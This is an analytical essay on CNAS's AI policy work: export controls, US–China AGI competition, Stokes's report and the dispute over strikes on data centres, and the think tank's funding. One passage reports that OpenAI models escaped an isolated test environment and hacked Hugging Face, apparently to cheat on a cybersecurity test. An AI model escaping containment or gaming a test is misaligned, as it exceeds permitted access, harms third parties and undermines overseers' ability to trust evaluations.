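Even when testing does improve a weapon, it takes time. Suppose a weapon stays useful for T months before the enemy adapts, and testing takes d of them. Let p₀ be its effectiveness per month if untested and p₁ its effectiveness after testing. Testing first is the better military choice only if

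p₁(T − d) > p₀T, or p₁/p₀ > T/(T − d).

With a six-month test and a useful life of ten years, testing has to make the weapon only about 5 percent more effective to be worth the delay. If the useful life is one year, testing has to double the weapon's effectiveness. Testing is therefore easy to defend on military grounds for a warship, but much harder for drone software that the enemy will learn to jam within months. Militaries can reduce the delay by fielding a weapon while they are still testing it, but they will then find some faults in combat. This calculation leaves out harm to civilians and the risk of escalation, so a commander who cares only about effectiveness will skip some tests that everyone else would want.

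### Export controls

Export controls are the hardest case for this argument. According to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), Janet Egan and Michelle Nie want controls on chipmaking equipment as well as chips. They argue that limits on chips restrict what China can buy now, while limits on equipment restrict what it can make for years to come. The controls seem to have had an effect, since some Chinese developers have responded to the shortage of compute by gaining unauthorised access to American models and copying their capabilities.

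Scharre himself has made the main objection, warning in *To Stay Ahead on AI, the U.S. Needs to Work with China* (2023) that the chip controls could speed up China's drive for independence. China was importing over $400 billion of chips a year, so foreign suppliers had a strong reason to design products without American technology so they could keep selling there. Chinese data centres would turn to domestic suppliers, whose revenue would grow. Because chips improve while the legal threshold stays the same, the controls would cover more of the market every year. He preferred to keep Chinese commercial companies dependent on American technology and to deny sales only for military use or human rights abuses. He did support the controls on chipmaking equipment.

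By 2025 he was criticising the Trump administration for moving to sell advanced chips to China. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier position, though circumstances may explain it. If the export controls had already pushed China towards self-sufficiency, resuming sales would give up the benefits of the controls without undoing that damage.

Scharre's 2023 plan also depended on separating civilian buyers from military ones. He thought it was wrong to assume that any civilian advance in China would help its military. Remler is less willing to separate them, arguing that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the Communist Party. If Remler is right, limiting sales to commercial companies would be hard to enforce.

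It is hard to tell how much the controls have sped up China's push for self-reliance. In February 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5, a model compatible with Huawei's chips that scored just behind leading American models on popular coding benchmarks. The release is a sign of growing independence, but Beijing wanted self-reliance long before the controls. Remler traces the party's belief that technology decides great-power competition back to at least 1978.

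The damage to cooperation is easier to see, because China's negotiators made export controls their priority in 2024. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, notes that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while expanding its sanctions and export controls, and warns that competition could overshadow the dialogue.

Some critics, including Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, dispute the claim that China is racing to build AGI. Their view has some support at CNAS. Remler describes AI Plus, a 2025 Chinese initiative to spread AI through the government and the economy, and Ruby Scanlon has spoken of Beijing's "diffusion agenda". But Remler also notes that China's latest five-year plan puts AI first among frontier technologies, and Chinese companies are clearly building advanced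 models.

If Sheehan and Ó hÉigeartaigh are right, Americans have less reason to fear that slowing down would hand AGI to China, but they still have reason to keep chips from China's military and surveillance agencies. Talk of a race could also cause one. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that describing AI as a contest of us against them gives China an incentive to join a risky arms race.

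### Three other positions at CNAS

Drexel puts much more weight on an American lead than Scharre does. He thinks China is so unlikely to cooperate that even near-equal capabilities are hazardous, because the two countries would push each other into a race to the bottom. He therefore argues that the United States should seek "decisive technical superiority" and talk less about risks. He tells safety advocates who fear such a race that it is already under way and that no better alternative is feasible. He would still continue diplomacy on military AI and nuclear command and, more quietly, on AI safety.

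This argument's weakness is the period before the United States gains superiority. If near-parity is dangerous, a long race to get past it is dangerous too, and the American lead in models is still short. Superiority may not last either. Drexel himself notes that America's decisive nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union was very short-lived.

Remler rejects the "AI race" framing in *Red Lines* but still treats Chinese AI as a serious and growing threat. He wants officials to measure what Chinese systems can do rather than how far behind they are. A Chinese model that can run a cyber campaign by itself endangers Americans even if an American model is better. He writes that relative rankings breed complacency when the American lead grows and "defeatism when the gap narrows". Most of his six recommendations are ways to gather more information, such as official risk assessments within 72 hours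 of a Chinese model's release, classified adversarial testing and monthly meetings with allies.

Remler's reasoning weakens the claim that an American lead provides safety, because a capable Chinese model would still be dangerous even if the United States were ahead. The same reasoning should apply to American models, though he thinks Western researchers have exaggerated their risks. A month after his report came out, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

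Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan responded in CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026). They took the attack for an attempt to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and a clear example of misalignment. They set four priorities:

- advancing alignment science, by bringing AI companies together and assuring them that good-faith cooperation on alignment would not break antitrust law
- managing the risks of internal models, by extending government evaluation to powerful systems that companies use but have not released
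- increasing information flows, through mandatory reporting of serious incidents
- expanding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main hub for technical expertise on advanced AI, which has about $10 million a year while its British counterpart has about $88 million

None of these measures would require a company to slow down. Evaluating internal models could cause delays if companies had to wait for the results, but Scanlon and Egan do not say what should happen when a model fails. The companies' meetings come closest to requiring a slowdown, because their aim is to stop capabilities from "pulling far ahead of adequate alignment". Scanlon and Egan doubt that alignment research can be hurried. If it can't, the only way to keep the gap small is to develop capabilities more slowly.

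## Criticism of CNAS as hawkish and dependent on its funders

Critics accuse CNAS of being hawkish, meaning its authors favour military strength, pressure and the use of force over restraint and accommodation. Some also say it depends on companies that profit from such policies. These charges need separate evidence, because a researcher can make reckless recommendations without corporate funding, or be right about bombers while working for an employer that takes money from a bomber manufacturer.

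### Stokes's report on AGI

The most heated recent dispute concerns *Superpowers and AGI*, the August 2026 report in which Stokes recommends talks with China, an exercise on stopping a Chinese AGI, and preparations to steal the technology. He assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, without predicting whether it will arrive, and asks how it would change the balance of power.

Much of his analysis is sober. According to CNAS's summary, he thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but matters less to Chinese developers than to Silicon Valley, and perhaps always will. He also does not think the first country to build AGI would automatically dominate. It would still have to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence, and the technology would have to do valuable work more cheaply than the alternatives.

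He describes five ways in which AGI could shift power: faster economic growth, control over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and political effects that follow from the rest. He then considers what each government would face while both are pursuing AGI, when one is close to it, when only one has it, and when both do. He warns that these phases may blur together because nobody may be able to tell when AGI has arrived.

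Stokes makes nine recommendations. Besides the three above, he wants Washington to keep American technology from aiding Chinese AI, to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the best models, and to cushion the effects of AGI on society. Neither the summary nor the recommendations mention military strikes, though the exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" comes closest.

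### The dispute over strikes

In early September the South China Morning Post reported that Stokes had gone further and wanted the government to consider the feasibility of diplomatic, espionage, cyber and "kinetic" measures to stop China from reaching AGI first. The kinetic measures would be physical attacks on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, possibly before the system was finished. Other outlets picked up the story, including The Star in *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026).

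Stokes also spoke at an online event that week. According to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need before deciding on extreme measures. He acknowledged that strikes could lead to all-out war between the two countries.

Accounts of Stokes's position differ. An AI-generated entry in an OECD database is titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). The passages that journalists quote from his report are more cautious. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that "data centers can be bombed with conventional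 munitions". A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

On this evidence, Stokes treated strikes as an option that officials should study but did not recommend carrying them out. The headline wording "urged to consider" is therefore fair, but "proposes" overstates Stokes's position. Attributing the idea to CNAS as a whole is also misleading.

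William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, told the South China Morning Post that strikes would "risk starting a shooting war between two nuclear armed powers". He called attacking data centres because of how China might later use them "the height of recklessness". Stokes had conceded the risk of war, so the two may disagree more about whether strikes deserve serious planning than about the danger.

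Stokes has a reasonable case for planning. Officials who have never thought about a Chinese breakthrough might make worse decisions in a crisis, and an exercise could convince them that strikes would fail. Data centres are also already military targets; the South China Morning Post noted that Iran had bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But the recommended exercise is about when and how to intervene. Participants should also consider whether to intervene at all, and one of them should play a Chinese leader deciding how to retaliate.

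A simple calculation shows how much a strike would have to achieve. Let p be the probability that the target would otherwise produce an AGI that seriously harmed the United States, and q the probability that a strike would prevent this. Let H be the harm from that AGI, w the probability that the strike would start a war, and W the harm from the war. On average, a strike prevents more harm than it causes only if

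p × q × H > w × W.

If p and q are both 50 percent and the risk of war is 25 percent, the Chinese AGI would have to be worse than a war between nuclear powers to justify the strike. These numbers are only illustrative, but it is hard to time a strike so that p and q are both high. p is low before China finishes training a system, because American intelligence will be less sure what it is, and q is low afterwards, because China can copy the system to other data centres.

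Stokes's own doubts further weaken the case for strikes. If AGI might arrive without anyone noticing, officials can't be sure what they are bombing, and strikes would prevent less harm if AGI doesn't automatically bring dominance. A commentary from The Dispatch that CNAS (2025) posted on its website the previous December urged humility because no one knows whether AGI is possible.

The idea of a "laggard state" also applies to both countries. The United States is currently ahead, so Chinese planners could use the same reasoning to justify sabotaging American data centres, the kind of attack that Stokes wants Washington to study. In theory, the threat of sabotage could deter both governments from trying to pull far ahead, much as nuclear weapons deter attack, but it could also make each want to strike first.

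According to the South China Morning Post, he defended stealing Chinese AGI technology as legally and normatively justified because of China's alleged theft of American intellectual property. He also noted that for decades American intelligence agencies had not organised themselves to steal technological secrets. Theft is much less likely than bombing to start a war, and it would spread the technology rather than destroy it. It could still spoil any agreement that requires the two governments to let each other's experts see how their systems work.

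### Reactions in China and an alternative from RAND

Hu Xijin, the retired editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, responded within days. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (胡, 2026), a commentary for the news site ifeng, he wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and then attack American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region, as well as targets in the United States. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible.

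This looks like a security dilemma, since an American discussion of force led to a Chinese call for more weapons. But Hu is a commentator rather than an official, and he had called for a faster nuclear build-up many times before he responded to Stokes. He also presented his threats as a way to prevent war by making Americans afraid to attack.

Official relations seem to have suffered little, since the two governments still agreed in September to continue their AI safety talks. Chinese officials may have discounted the report or thought it made talks more urgent.

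Researchers can take the dangers of AGI seriously without recommending that the United States prepare to stop China from building it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for the RAND Corporation, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster, whatever course AGI takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. This strategy would frighten China less than plans for intervention, though Beijing could still see some of those counters as threatening. It would also be little help if a single breakthrough gave China an overwhelming advantage, the case that worries Stokes.

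CNAS promoted the report in its newsletter on 2 September, before the story about strikes appeared. Neither Stokes nor CNAS seems to have publicly answered Hartung or Hu since then. A short clarification from Stokes would have been useful, particularly on whether his exercise could lead to the conclusion that the United States should not intervene.

The report is hawkish in places because Stokes wants officials to study using force against a nuclear power, though he also wants talks with it. Hartung's warning is a strong argument against striking but a weaker one against studying whether to strike.

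### The money from defence companies

The best-known investigation of CNAS's funding is *The Military-Industrial-Think Tank Complex* (2021), by the Revolving Door Project, a Washington group that monitors corporate influence on the federal government. The group's researchers compared CNAS's policy papers with its published list of donors, looking for recommendations that would benefit a donor. They found 29 defence companies among the donors. The largest was Northrop Grumman, which makes the B-21 stealth bomber.

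One of their main examples was a CNAS paper on the B-21 that did not disclose the company's donations. They also charged that CNAS tends to equate the interests of American business with those of the United States.

The paper should have disclosed that Northrop Grumman, which makes the bomber, helps fund CNAS, however good its argument was. But the example does not show that Northrop Grumman changed anything in the paper. An independent analyst might also support a long-range stealth bomber for the Pacific, where distances are great and bases are vulnerable. Because the researchers were looking for recommendations that helped donors, their examples can't be used to estimate how often CNAS authors recommended things that donors would dislike.

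In 2025 the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, put CNAS's funding from Pentagon contractors at $6.6 million over five years. That is about $1.3 million a year, or roughly 9 percent of the centre's 2024 revenue. CNAS could probably survive losing that much money, but it would have to cut staff or find other donors, so its managers have some reason to keep contractors happy.

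In recent years, CNAS's donors have also included technology companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies sell computing services to the government and would benefit if the armed forces adopted AI faster. The defence contractors have more at stake in AI than they did in 2021, because the Pentagon now wants to spend far more on drones.

### CNAS's replies

CNAS answers such concerns with standing policies. It has a rule against taking institutional positions, and under its Intellectual Independence Policy it keeps sole editorial control over its ideas, projects, publications and events. It also says it does not lobby or advocate on behalf of outside interests, and that it limits foreign-funded work to genuine research. It publishes a list of its donors on its website every year.

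The rule on institutional positions protects authors who disagree with their colleagues. But a think tank could let all its authors write freely and still lean one way because of whom it hired. Foreign critics also give the rule little weight. Hu, for example, treated Stokes as typical of American scholars who move between think tanks and government, and suggested that he might one day return to office.

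The independence policy addresses the most serious accusation, that donors can dictate or edit conclusions, but outsiders can't easily check whether CNAS follows it. Authors might also avoid subjects that could upset a donor without being told to. Funding can also affect which questions get studied. If companies pay for a project on how the military can adopt drones, and nobody pays for one on whether it should buy fewer, CNAS will publish more about adoption even if all of its work is honest.

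CNAS publishes its donors, which answers the charge of secrecy and made the Revolving Door Project's comparison possible. But it lists donations in broad ranges, so the exact amounts are often unclear. Someone reading a paper about the B-21 also won't see that the bomber's manufacturer is a donor unless they check the list on the website. CNAS could fix this by naming any donor with a direct financial interest in a paper's recommendations at the front of that paper.

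### Does the money shape the conclusions?

CNAS authors often support policies that suit defence companies, but this alone is weak evidence that the companies influence them. Northrop Grumman, for example, could fund researchers who already think the United States needs more bombers, and their papers would look much the same as if its money had changed their minds.

Even then, the money would matter, because it would let researchers who agree with the donors write more, hold more events and meet more officials, while those who disagree struggle to find a salary. This could give one side too much weight in the public debate without any author being dishonest. The same goes for Quincy, which began with money from Charles Koch's and George Soros's foundations, both of which wanted a less interventionist foreign policy, though this does not make its figures wrong.

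RAND gets most of its money from the US government, much of it from the military, yet it published Frelinger and Mueller's proposal not to try to win the race to AGI. Close financial ties to the Pentagon evidently don't rule out such advice. But government departments and weapons companies want different things from research, so RAND's example is weaker evidence about funding from contractors.

A better test is whether CNAS authors take positions that would cost its donors money. Their opposition to selling advanced chips to China is weak evidence that they are independent of donors such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and defence companies. Ending those sales would close a large market to American companies, but Nvidia, which makes the chips, would lose the most. Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy the chips in huge quantities, and may find them easier to get if Chinese customers can't have them.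 Defence companies lose little from the controls, and may even gain if relations with China get worse.

Egan and Sanders argued that national security should come before the sales of one of the most valuable companies in the United States. Their argument is much better evidence against the other charge, that CNAS equates American interests with business interests. CNAS's work on building compute partnerships abroad fits that charge better, because such partnerships would bring business to American chipmakers and cloud companies.

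Rules on cloud computing would be a harder test of CNAS's independence. Chinese companies that can't buy advanced chips can rent them over the internet, and cloud companies would lose customers if this were strictly limited. The Commerce Department has issued an interim rule on such remote access. If CNAS researchers called for tougher limits than Amazon, Google and Microsoft wanted, that would be good evidence that they are independent.

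Some other CNAS positions already count against this criticism. Scanlon and Egan's proposals on incident reporting and government evaluation would create work and possible delays for Google and Microsoft. Scharre's suggested ban on autonomous weapons that target people would close off a market for some arms manufacturers. Both ideas are fairly mild, since large companies can usually afford to comply with reporting rules and Scharre thinks militaries might accept his ban.

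Companies can also influence research without funding it. CNAS's *Red Lines* acknowledges the help of dozens of experts from government, industry and civil society, who took part in a roundtable or gave interviews. Such conversations are hard to avoid because companies know more about their models than anyone else. They also give companies a chance to explain their view of the problem before the writing begins, and this kind of influence doesn't appear on donor lists.

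### The funding of the AI safety project

Neither the Revolving Door Project's study nor Quincy's figure is about the AI safety project. The study came out the year before CNAS launched the project, and Quincy's figure covers contractors, while the project's known funder is Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's two grants for AI work total about $13.5 million, roughly twice what Quincy counted from all Pentagon contractors, though over six years rather than five. A philanthropic funder worried about catastrophic risk may therefore have influenced CNAS's AI work more than any weapons company did. Other critics have objected to the idea of an AI race, but their objections do not depend on who paid for the research.

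The same caution applies to Open Philanthropy's funding. Open Philanthropy wanted research on the dangers of advanced AI and on compute governance, and CNAS produced it. But Scharre had warned about unsafe military AI in 2019, three years before the project began, so Open Philanthropy probably chose him partly because he already shared its concerns.

Donor control alone also does not explain the project's later history. After years of support from a funder concerned with AI risk, CNAS changed the project's wording from "Safety" to "Security". If the funder's concern with risk had driven the wording, one would expect the opposite change. CNAS may instead have been adapting to officials in Washington, who had become more interested in beating China than in AI safety. It is also possible that Open Philanthropy approved of the change, because an American lead in compute could help control dangerous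 AI.
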